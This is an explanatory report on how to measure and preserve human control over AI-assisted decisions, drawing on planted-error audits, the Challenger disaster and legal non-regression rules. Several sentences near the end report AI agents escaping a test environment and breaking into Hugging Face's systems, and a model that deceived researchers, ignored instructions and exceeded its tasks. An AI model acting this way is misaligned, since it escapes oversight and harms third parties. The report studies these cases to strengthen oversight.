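Comparing the present with the past, or with a group that works without AI, shows how much influence people have lost but not whether they still have enough. An agency needs a normative target, or required level of control, to judge that. It also needs a measure that falls when people lose influence, but many of the measures proposed so far mainly track how much people use AI.

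### Proposed measures

Kulveit and colleagues suggest metrics for the economy, culture and the state. Most of them could change without any loss of human influence.

| Area | Some of the proposed metrics | How they could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labor and capital; the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes; unsupervised spending by AI systems | Managers may still be able to overrule the decisions |
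| Culture | The share of popular content that people create; how many people have relationships with AI, and how deep these are | People may choose AI freely and be able to stop |
| State | The complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can understand them; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | Laws were complex long before AI |

They also want to track how influence passes between these areas, for example through AI's role in lobbying. They leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces human influence, and how weak that influence can become before it is dangerous. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, already gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society.

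The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many such proposals don't distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If every programmer uses AI to write code, they may be getting more of what they want. The post suggests also interviewing users and asking how well people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can carry out a particular idea has more control than one who picks from whatever an AI generates.

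A more formal approach is to measure what people could achieve if they wanted to. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power as

power = log₂ Σ*C*²

where *C* is roughly the probability that the person would attain a given goal if they pursued it, and the sum covers all possible goals. They argue for the exponent of 2, which favors reliable options over uncertain ones. Suppose an official can approve, refuse, reduce or postpone a payment, and the chosen outcome always follows. Each *C* is 1, so the official's power is log₂ 4 = 2. If each outcome follows only half the time when the official chooses it, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the power is log₂ 1 = 0, the same as having only one possible outcome.

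This definition measures influence rather than adoption, and it can account for what people know about their options. But it requires a model of how the world works and how people behave, which nobody has for a whole government. A designer can still use the idea by testing whether people get the outcome they choose.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, studied a narrower kind of lost influence by analyzing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might ask an AI model to write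 a public comment and send it without noticing that it misstates their view.

A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a second rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts a moderate rating as close enough to a severe one.

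The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have actually adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. The true rates of harm are probably higher, since people may not notice it or return to report it.

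Whether 0.076% is a lot depends on the reference point. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, it would mean 76,000 severe cases daily. Another reference point is how often friends or websites would have misled the same people, but the study did not measure this. There is also no agreed acceptable rate.

The trend is also hard to interpret. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They rated every month's conversations by the same method, which prevents the raters' standards from drifting. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

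The increase came around the time that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so the releases can't fully explain it. A shift toward riskier topics can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Alternatively, fewer people may have left feedback about ordinary mistakes as the models made fewer of them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause, so the trend is weak evidence that Claude's users in general were losing influence.

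Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. They did so even when they seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs, though not when they had acted against their values. User approval is therefore a poor guide to an acceptable level. The study covers only people's control over their own beliefs and choices. Someone might think clearly while using Claude and still be unable to get a wrongful refusal of benefits reversed.

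### Testing reviewers with planted errors

To find out whether people merely rubber-stamp an AI system's decisions, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes sending human overseers examples that they should flag and seeing whether they do. Airports use a similar test, in which software adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage. A benefits office could test its reviewers as follows:

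1. An auditor writes fictional claims with known correct answers and gives each one a wrong AI recommendation.
2. The auditor mixes these into the reviewers' ordinary work.
3. The auditor records which errors the reviewers flag.
4. The auditor follows each flagged claim to see whether the office corrects the decision, and how quickly.
5. The auditor removes the fictional claims before they affect any payments or statistics.

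Unlike test objections, planted errors show whether the office can catch a mistake before anyone has to complain.

Following the claims to the end matters because institutions can fail even when reviewers don't, as a commenter on the post points out. Managers may avoid acting for fear of legal liability, or act too slowly. Suppose reviewers flag 80 of 100 planted errors, managers accept 60 of those flags, and the office corrects 45 decisions in time. The reviewers' catch rate is 80%, but people have changed the outcome in only 45% of cases.

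A reviewer could also catch every planted error by flagging every claim, so the auditor should report how many correct recommendations reviewers flag. If the auditor plants too many errors, reviewers may expect them and look harder than usual. Adding 500 planted errors a year to 50,000 real claims raises the share of wrong recommendations by about one percentage point, which may be small enough not to change how reviewers work.

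### Existing standards for human control

Several laws and political statements already require people to keep control, but they generally don't specify how much.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used for hiring and credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But someone can be aware of this bias and still give in to it. The duties don't apply yet, and an annotated text of *Article 14* gives start dates of December 2027 and August 2028.

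The article sets a number for one case, the remote identification of people from their face or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. If each person independently misses 20% of false matches, both will miss only 4%. But if the same misleading image fools them both, the second person adds little. Because the rule guarantees only that two people are present, a test is needed to show how much influence they have.

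For weapons, the best-known standard is "meaningful human control", which the British organization Article 36 brought into diplomatic debate in 2013. Governments have since disagreed about what it requires, and US policy instead refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a proposal to ban autonomous weapons from being used independently of people and to agree on levels of autonomy. Agreement on levels is necessary because a ban alone might still allow a soldier to approve each target after a two-second look.

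In November 2024, US president Joe Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement clearly limits who may decide, but not how far AI may shape the information those people receive. A president with six minutes to respond to a warning that an AI system produced and interpreted would be in control only in a narrow sense. The statement also includes no way to verify compliance. Under a Cold War missile treaty, inspectors could use neutron readings to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody has a comparable way to inspect an AI system for potentially harmful behavior.

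On November 30, 2026, UK prime minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for a proposed "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries. One is that AI does what people want, and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. This is closer to a testable standard, because an auditor can measure whether people notice a fault and stop it. However, The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had just warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations". Governments could therefore agree on a level of control that nobody yet knows how to guarantee for more powerful systems.

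To turn any of these standards into a target, a designer has to specify who must be able to do what, how quickly and how reliably. "Able to override" might become "reviewers catch at least 70% of planted errors, and the office corrects them before payment is due".

### The case for a required level

A required level doesn't depend on the past having been good. If reviewers caught only half of an AI system's errors in its first year, a baseline fixed at that rate would let them go on missing half without raising an alarm. With a required level of 70%, the shortfall would be clear immediately. A required level can also be set for a new kind of decision that has no earlier record.

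Unlike a rolling baseline, a required level of control doesn't fall when results get worse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compare what AI systems can do with people's capacity to control them. They note that a widening gap may still be safe, while a gap that stays the same may already be dangerous. Knowing the trend is therefore not enough to tell whether the gap is safe.

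One way to choose the level is to start from the harm that an office is willing to tolerate:

required catch rate = 1 − (errors allowed through ÷ errors made)

Suppose an AI system gets 2% of 10,000 claims wrong, which is 200 errors, and the office decides that no more than 60 may reach claimants. Reviewers then have to catch at least 140 of the 200 errors, or 70%.

If the system improves and makes only 100 errors, the same limit requires a catch rate of just 40%. This is reasonable if the only aim is to limit wrong decisions, but reviewers who catch 40% of errors would offer little protection if an update made the system worse again. To preserve human influence, the office should base the required rate on a plausible bad year instead of the latest good one.

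### The case against

People disagree about how much control is enough. Claimants may want reviewers to catch 95% of errors, while the office may say it can manage only 60%. The formula does not settle this disagreement, because people must still agree on how many errors to tolerate. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no universal safety threshold, because neither AI capability nor human control has an agreed measure.

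Some people may also prefer to leave decisions to AI. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as disempowering in itself, and they acknowledge that users' approval of some conversations may reflect a real wish to defer. That wish is a good reason not to force people to review an AI model's restaurant suggestions. It is a much weaker reason not to require human review in a benefits office, where claimants usually can't choose whether AI handles their case. One person's willingness to trust the system also shouldn't remove another's right to have a mistake corrected.

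An office can meet a target without preserving human control. It might persuade the auditor to plant easier errors, warn reviewers before a test or train them only on the kinds of errors the test includes. It might also ask for a lower target once it starts to fail. A fixed baseline can be manipulated in some of the same ways, but an office has less reason to do so if nothing happens when its result falls.

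The target can also hide a long decline. If the target is 70%, an office whose reviewers catch 95% of errors can lose 25 points before it falls below the target. Managers may even treat the target as the amount of review they need to pay for, and stop funding any review beyond that.

### One indicator against four reference points

Suppose an office's reviewers, who work with an AI system, caught 80% of planted errors in a 2025 test, and their rate falls by 4 percentage points each year. A randomly chosen comparison group of reviewers does its daily work without the system but takes the same test. Its rate falls by 1 point a year, perhaps because of heavier workloads. The required level is 70%.

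| Year | Errors caught | Loss since 2025 (points) | Gap to average of previous three years (points) | Gap to comparison group (points) | 70% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 80% | 0 | – | 0 | Met |
| 2026 | 76% | 4 | – | 3 | Met |
| 2027 | 72% | 8 | – | 6 | Met |
| 2028 | 68% | 12 | 8 | 9 | Missed |
| 2029 | 64% | 16 | 8 | 12 | Missed |
| 2030 | 60% | 20 | 8 | 15 | Missed |

Suppose each of the three comparisons triggers an alarm when its gap exceeds 10 points, and the target triggers one as soon as the office misses it.

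With the **fixed baseline**, the alarm goes off in 2028 and stays on. By 2030 it shows the full loss of 20 points. However, it can't show whether the original 80% was good enough, and an alarm that is already on can't warn of a sudden drop.

The **rolling baseline** never triggers an alarm, because the gap stays at 8 points. It would be useful if the rate fell from 64% in 2029 to 50% in 2030, because the gap would jump to 18 points and set off a new alarm. The fixed and target alarms would both have already been on for two years.

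Comparison with the **comparison group** triggers an alarm in 2029. By 2030, it suggests that working with the AI system accounts for 15 of the 20 points lost. If the comparison group had fallen to 65%, the gap would be only 5 points and the alarm would stay off, although claimants would be no better protected.

The target triggers an alarm in 2028, the first year below 70%. It gives no warning while the rate falls from 80% to 72%, and it can't show why the rate fell.

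These dates assume that the auditor knows the exact catch rate, but with 500 planted errors a year, the margin of error is about 4 points. The date of the target alarm therefore depends on whether the office or the auditor has the burden of proof. If the office must show with 95% confidence that it meets the target, the alarm goes off in 2027, when the range is about 68% to 76%. It doesn't go off until 2029, when the range is about 60% to 68%, if the auditor must show with the same confidence that the office misses the target. Putting the burden on the office is safer, because the office controls the system and can pay for a larger test.

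### A layered design

Each alarm misses something that another can catch, so an agency should use all four reference points and give each a different purpose:

1. **A required level for action.** If the catch rate is below 70%, the office must stop relying on the AI system's recommendations for the affected claims until its reviewers pass a new test.
2. **A fixed baseline for early warning.** If the rate has fallen by more than 6 points since 2025, the office must publish an explanation and a plan. In the example, this happens in 2027, a year before the rate falls below 70%. A smaller trigger would cause too many false alarms, because the margin of error for a change between two years is about 5 points.
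3. **A rolling baseline for sudden drops.** If the rate is more than 10 points below its recent average, the auditor investigates within weeks.
4. **A comparison group for finding the cause.** If most of the loss comes from working with AI, the office could have its reviewers spend part of each month working without it. If the comparison group has fallen just as far, the office should look at workloads and training instead.

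A poor result in the comparison group should never cancel one of the other alarms.

This design depends partly on the planted errors remaining realistic. As an AI system improves, its remaining mistakes may become harder to spot, so reviewers could still catch 80% of the kinds of errors made in 2025 while missing most of the system's actual errors. The auditor could take half the planted errors from a stored 2025 set and half from mistakes found in the past year, and report the results separately to show both whether reviewers have changed and how well they can handle the present system. The stored errors must also stay secret, or reviewers will learn to recognize them.

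Another assumption is that control doesn't collapse between tests. If the auditor spreads 500 planted errors evenly over the year, each month has only about 42, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Monthly results would therefore reveal a collapse but not a moderate drop.

The design also assumes that catching errors is the kind of influence that matters. Reviewers might correct every departure from the rules even if nobody can change the rules themselves. The agency should therefore test other powers separately, such as changing a rule or shutting the system down, and set a required level for each instead of averaging the results.

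Finally, the office must be able to manage without the AI system, or the office can't act when it misses the target. It should decide in advance which claims people would handle first, keep enough trained staff for those, and practice switching to manual handling every year.

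## Stopping an organization's acceptance criteria from drifting

An office that misses its required level of control can retrain its reviewers, or it can decide that a slightly lower level is good enough. If it keeps lowering the level, its target becomes a rolling baseline. Normalization of deviance is the process by which an organization comes to accept departures from its own safety standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the idea in a 1996 book about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had followed the agency's rules and believed that the launch was safe.

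### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each of the shuttle's booster rockets was built in segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against hot gas. Under the design specifications, gas should not have eroded the rings at all. But engineers found erosion on the primary rings in 14 of the 24 missions before the disaster, as Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) report in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*.

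NASA repeatedly went through the same steps. Engineers saw a sign of danger, the agency officially acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, managers officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after a later shuttle disaster, describes the first acceptance as a turning point. Engineers had concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage, so they took later erosion as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. They added each worse case to their "experience base", which the board says stretched like an elastic waistband.

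The standard for each flight therefore came from earlier flights instead of the original design. Suppose engineers accept erosion up to 20% deeper than the worst that a shuttle has survived. After five such steps, the limit is about 2.5 times the original one, although no single step looks large.

The safe returns were weak evidence that the risk was acceptable, though each one seemed to confirm it. Even if each flight with erosion had a 19% chance of disaster, 14 such flights in a row would return safely about one time in twenty. According to the board, NASA moved the joint from its most serious risk category to a lower one that assumed a working backup. In the month before the launch, it closed the problem in its reporting system.

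One of the stronger warnings came in January 1985, when a shuttle launched after three exceptionally cold nights and hot gas got past a primary O-ring and reached the backup. Engineers realized they needed to test how cold affects the rings, but the tests had low priority because the erosion was within their experience, the backup ring was undamaged, and such cold seemed unlikely to return.

On the eve of *Challenger*'s launch, the forecast was about −1°C. Engineers at the booster contractor wanted a delay, but they didn't have enough data to show how the O-rings would perform below 12°C. Managers asked them for evidence that flying was dangerous, so the lack of data counted against a delay. NASA should have treated the missing data as a reason not to fly. One manager later said they had been taking "essentially the same risk" as on every flight since they first saw erosion in the rings.

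NASA's reviews should have caught the drift in its acceptance criteria for O-ring erosion, but they had no independent view of the problem. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy" in *System Effects*. Nobody hid the erosion, and everyone at the agency knew about it. But senior reviewers relied on the project engineers' own analysis, so all four levels of review approved the same conclusion.

### Whether the lesson held

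On February 1, 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had hit its wing during launch. Foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions, although the design specifications did not allow it.

After *Challenger*, NASA began recording all anomalies, analyzing trends and including astronauts in launch decisions. Yet when a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster in October 2002, managers gave the problem a lower status than similar earlier ones, then postponed the deadline for a fix until after *Columbia*'s flight. NASA classed foam strikes as "in-family", meaning within its experience. It had created this category after *Challenger* so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention, but familiar ones got less as a result.

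The commission that investigated *Challenger* called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all safety work. NASA set up the office without that authority, and safety staff at its centers still got their funding from the programs they oversaw. Budget decisions by the White House and Congress later undid other improvements.

*Columbia* is good evidence that one agency repeated its mistake, but weaker evidence for Vaughan's general theory, because she worked on the investigation board's staff and helped it compare the two accidents. NASA also grounded shuttles, sometimes for months, when a problem such as faulty wiring posed an obvious danger. Its standards slipped on ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

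Sedlar and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere by reviewing 33 studies from industries including oil, nuclear power, aviation, rail and health care. They found similar themes across the main industries, including pressure to produce and a lack of bad consequences. For example, train drivers had come to interpret signals in ways that let trains move faster. But the review included only papers that already discussed normalization of deviance or a similar idea. Thirteen are conceptual papers, several others are case studies of accidents, and the reviewers did not rate the quality of the evidence. The review can therefore show how researchers use the idea, but not how often organizations drift.

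Hindsight can also make drift look more dangerous than it is. Suppose 100 organizations relax a safety rule after years without an accident, and three of them later have a disaster. Investigators who study only those three will find a relaxed rule every time, and they won't see the 97 that came to no harm. Some of those rules may have been unnecessary. To show that relaxing a rule raises the risk, researchers would also need to know how often disasters happen to organizations that keep their rules. An agency doesn't need to know how often drift ends in disaster to check whether its own standard has moved.

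### The argument about AI developers

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that leading AI companies face the same conditions as organizations that drifted into disaster, and identifies four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Earlier case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA had already delayed *Challenger*'s launch several times | Companies and countries compete to be first |
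| False assurance from success | Shuttles kept returning despite erosion | Each release without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for |
| Structural secrecy | Before the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, operators handled faults informally and did not report them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
| Weak independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, which crashed twice | Developers write, run and enforce their own safety tests |

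Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their three cases show how drift works but not how often it leads to failure. They also concede that AI developers are much more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were, and that the evidence so far fits learning as well as drift. As a partial test, they propose checking whether developers' revisions follow new safety information, as expected if they are learning, or competitive events, as expected if they are drifting.

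### What the developers changed

Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publish frameworks that state which risks they test for and what safeguards they require. The changes below come from a Fortune report (2025), OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which lists earlier revisions.

| Date | Change | Reason or trigger | Effect |
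|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic allows six months between full evaluations instead of three | Frequent tests left too little time to improve them | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model; its previous limit was "medium" | A rival has already released a similar model | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic stops requiring one security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main danger | Looser |
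| February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promises to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever rivals do | Pausing alone could leave less careful developers in the lead | Looser |
| August 2026 | OpenAI strengthens monitoring and security | A security breach and evidence of dangerous hacking ability | Stricter |

The table leaves out many smaller changes, some of which made the rules stricter. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

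Timing makes two of Anthropic's changes harder to judge. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it finished its latest tests three days past the three-month limit, before it extended that limit to six months. It also narrowed the security standard in the month it first had to apply it. Its stated reasons may be sound, but in both cases the company relaxed a requirement around the time it became inconvenient.

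Anthropic (2026) gave reasons of both kinds for its February 2026 rewrite. The new safety information was that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. It also argued that governments had acted slowly and that no company could provide the strictest safeguards alone. An executive quoted by Semafor said more directly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining future safeguards to be easy to meet, and it deserves some credit for changing the promise openly instead. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguard, and that it added regular risk reports.

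OpenAI's August 2026 revision fits the learning explanation best. In July, AI agents OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Early results also suggested that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

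The record is therefore mixed, and Barkett's test is hard to apply. Leading companies release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a competitor's launch. Loosening a standard isn't proof of drift either, because a cautious first standard may turn out to be too strict.

### Marginal risk as a rolling baseline

Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. This analysis and OpenAI's clause about rivals both compare a model with those already available, so the baseline moves whenever a competitor releases something more dangerous.

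Suppose two developers take turns releasing models, and each new model may be up to 1 point riskier than the riskiest one already available. If the risk starts at 10 and each release adds the full point, it reaches 30 after twenty releases, even though every model passes. A fixed limit of 15 would have blocked the sixth release.

Marginal risk is a useful counterfactual comparison, because withholding a model may prevent little harm if a similar one is already available. But if two developers each use the other's models as the baseline, they are partly responsible for the risk that both call unavoidable.

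Anthropic's policy limits this problem in several ways. The company must also report the absolute risk, and if a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. If Anthropic develops a model that can automate AI research and clearly has no close rival, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Reporting the absolute risk is the most useful of these protections, because readers can track it across reports even when every marginal increase is small.

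In July 2026, Anthropic clarified the baseline for one of its thresholds for automated AI research, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. A steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The company wants to detect runaway acceleration, and past pace is a sensible baseline for that. But the measure would miss a case in which AI took over much of the research while progress from other sources slowed. A separate condition covers models that could replace the entire research staff.

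### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. In tests, the model reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Gangwar (2026) adds in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to work much better without human help.

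OpenAI's decision to give up a valuable product because of a test result is good evidence against the claim that competition always wins. NASA's managers failed to make a similar sacrifice on the eve of the *Challenger* launch. However, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month, so it was in a good position to wait. Deception is also an obvious warning sign, much like the faulty wiring for which NASA grounded its shuttles. A harder test would be a small, ambiguous fault that earlier models also had, without visible harm.

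OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes a better rule for such cases. Developers would have to document safety before continuing certain large training runs, which would put the burden of proof on people who want to proceed. OpenAI describes its guidelines as early ones.

### Telling learning from drift

An agency that measures human influence will sometimes have good reasons to revise its criteria, and it can make those revisions easier to judge.

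An organization should write its acceptance criterion before it sees the result. If an office is required to catch 70% of planted errors, catches 68%, and lowers the requirement to 65% in the same report, it turns a failure into a pass. It should record the failure and apply any new requirement only from the next test. Any temporary exception should have an end date and should not count as a precedent.

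An organization should keep dated versions of its acceptance criteria. Anthropic, for example, keeps its earlier policies online with the date of each. It lists marked-up comparisons for several small updates but not for the large rewrites of 2024 and 2026, which are the hardest to compare. When an organization removes or weakens a requirement, it should explain the change and state what new evidence led to it.

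**A separate body should approve changes.** Anthropic's chief executive and its officer for the policy propose revisions, and its board approves them after consulting the Trust. This is better than letting the people who run the tests change the criteria, but the final decision stays inside the company. An agency should give that decision to a body that doesn't depend on the office for money or information, unlike NASA's safety staff, who depended on the agency's programs for both. Outside testers are not a substitute, because evaluating a model is different from deciding what standard it must meet. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, for example, describes how four organizations will evaluate its models and safeguards.

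The office should test its reviewers against the original requirement as well as the current one and publish both results every year, even if it has good reasons for the new requirement. Suppose it lowers its 70% requirement by 3 points a year for four years, each time after a near miss. Reviewers who then catch 59% of errors pass the current requirement of 58% but miss the original by 11 points.

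AI developers could do the same. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classes Astra's hacking abilities as critical and requires stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI could also report whether those safeguards reduce the risk to "medium", the limit it set for itself before April 2025.

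## Fixing the reference point in law

An organization that sets its own standard can also lower it, unless a law forbids this. Non-regression, which some lawyers call standstill, is a legal rule that protection, once reached, may not be reduced, or may be reduced only with strong justification. The rule makes a past level of protection the reference point.

An absolute ban forbids any reduction, while a duty to justify allows one if the government shows good enough grounds. Suppose a benefits office has lost staff and wants 60 days instead of 30 to review an objection. An absolute ban would prevent the change. Under a duty to justify, the office could go ahead if it showed, for example, that it had tried to hire reviewers and had no less harmful option. Most of the rules below work as duties to justify or have other exceptions, even when their wording sounds absolute.

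### Five versions of the rule

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, requires governments to work toward rights such as health care and social security as far as their resources allow. In 1990, the committee that monitors the treaty concluded that a government must fully justify any deliberate step backward. It later described a strong presumption against cutting social security and put the burden of proof on the government. Spain met that burden in 2016, when the committee accepted its decision to reduce a prisoner's disability benefit by the cost of his upkeep.

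Since 1994, Article 23 of the Belgian constitution has guaranteed a life in keeping with human dignity, including social security, legal aid and a healthy environment. The courts inferred a standstill rule from it: lawmakers may not significantly reduce existing protection unless the general interest justifies it. In 2018, the Constitutional Court used this rule to strike down fees that a recent law had imposed on people receiving free legal aid.

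Since 2016, France's environmental code has stated that, in light of current scientific and technical knowledge, environmental protection must be constantly improved and may not be weakened. This principle binds ministers and officials but not parliament. In 2017, the highest administrative court struck down part of a decree that exempted some sports and leisure projects from any environmental assessment. The law that introduced the principle also banned neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees, but in 2020 parliament let sugar beet growers use them again temporarily. The Constitutional Council upheld the exception.

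Under the trade agreement between the European Union and Britain, neither side may let its labor or environmental protection fall below the level in place at the end of 2020. Failing to enforce the law counts as a reduction, but the rule applies only if the reduction affects trade or investment between them. The United States lost a case in 2017 because of a similar condition in its trade agreement with Central America. The panel found that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders protecting workers, but that the United States had not proved enough of an effect on trade.

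The fifth version concerns **judges**. In *Repubblika* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a complaint from a Maltese association about the prime minister's power over judicial appointments. According to Agence Europe's *Malta's system for appointing judges complies with EU law, Court confirms*, the court reasoned that countries join the EU voluntarily and commit themselves to its values, so a member may not change its laws in a way that reduces protection of the rule of law. Malta passed this test because the prime minister had held a decisive power over appointments since before the country joined in 2004, and a 2016 reform had added an independent body to assess candidates.

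Three months later, the CJEU used the principle against Poland, whose new disciplinary rules threatened the independence of its judges. According to a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2021), the principle should protect the EU's other values too. But a rule against moving backward is strictest for countries that started with strong protection. Malta passed the test, but another country might fail it by newly giving its prime minister the power that Malta's prime minister already had.

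### What counts as deterioration

How much a ban on decline protects depends on how the law defines decline. The EU's Water Framework Directive, which sorts waters into five ecological classes from high to bad, requires governments to prevent "deterioration" but originally did not define the word, and countries interpreted it differently. According to *Ground Breaking Landmark Case on Environmental Quality Standards* (van Rijswick and Backes, 2015), French law counted only a fall in a water body's overall class.

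The CJEU settled the question in a case about the river Weser in northern Germany. A federal agency had approved dredging so that larger container ships could reach Bremerhaven, Brake and Bremen. The work would speed up currents, move salty water upstream and silt up the riverbed outside the shipping channel. The agency accepted that parts of the river would get worse, but concluded that this was not deterioration because it expected them to stay in the same class. An environmental group sued, and a German court asked the CJEU what "deterioration" meant.

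In *Bund für Umwelt und Naturschutz Deutschland eV v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2015), known as the Weser ruling, the CJEU rejected the agency's interpretation. Under that interpretation, because the worst element determines a river's class, every other element could have declined to that level without legal consequences. No damage to a river already in the lowest class would have counted as deterioration.

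The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a river deteriorates as soon as any one quality element, such as fish or plants, falls by a class, even if the river's overall class stays the same. If an element is already in the lowest class, any further decline counts as deterioration. The table applies these rules to an imaginary river.

| | Before dredging | After dredging | Deterioration under the ruling? |
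|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | Poor | Poor | No |
| Plants | Good | Moderate | Yes |
| Invertebrates | High | High | No |
| Overall class | Poor | Poor | Yes, because of the plants |

Germany had also argued that only serious damage should count as deterioration. The CJEU replied that this would mean weighing damage to the river against economic interests when deciding whether the river had deteriorated. The directive allows that weighing only later, when a government decides whether a project qualifies for an exception.

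The ruling still allows some decline within a class. If each class covers 0.2 on the ecological quality ratio, the score for plants could fall from 0.79 to 0.61 without a breach, but a further drop to 0.59 would count as deterioration. CMS's *ECJ ruling clarifies “deterioration” under Water Framework Directive*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the court's adviser had proposed a stricter test. The CJEU's test is easier to apply because nobody has to argue about whether a decline of 0.01 matters. Because the class boundaries are fixed, repeated small declines eventually cross one.

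The same problem affects any composite indicator. For example, human review might be graded by its weakest element. If staff already have almost no time for review, an agency could take away their authority without lowering the grade. A non-regression rule therefore has to protect each element separately.

The Weser ruling also explains why a target needs a separate ban on decline. An early draft of the directive could have allowed a river in the high class to fall to good, because good was the target. The European Parliament proposed a separate duty to prevent this. A required catch rate for planted errors leaves the same gap, because a higher rate could fall to the required level and still meet it.

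### The reference date and the exceptions

A standstill rule can use a fixed or a rolling baseline. In a 2002 ruling, Belgium's Constitutional Court compared a new law with the protection in force when Article 23 took effect in 1994. Its later rulings usually compare a law with the one it replaces. The later approach protects improvements made since 1994, but it can miss a series of small cuts. Suppose a court treats any cut of more than 10% as significant, and lawmakers reduce a benefit by 8% five times. Each cut passes, but together they remove 34% of the benefit. The second cut would have failed if the court had compared the benefit with its original level.

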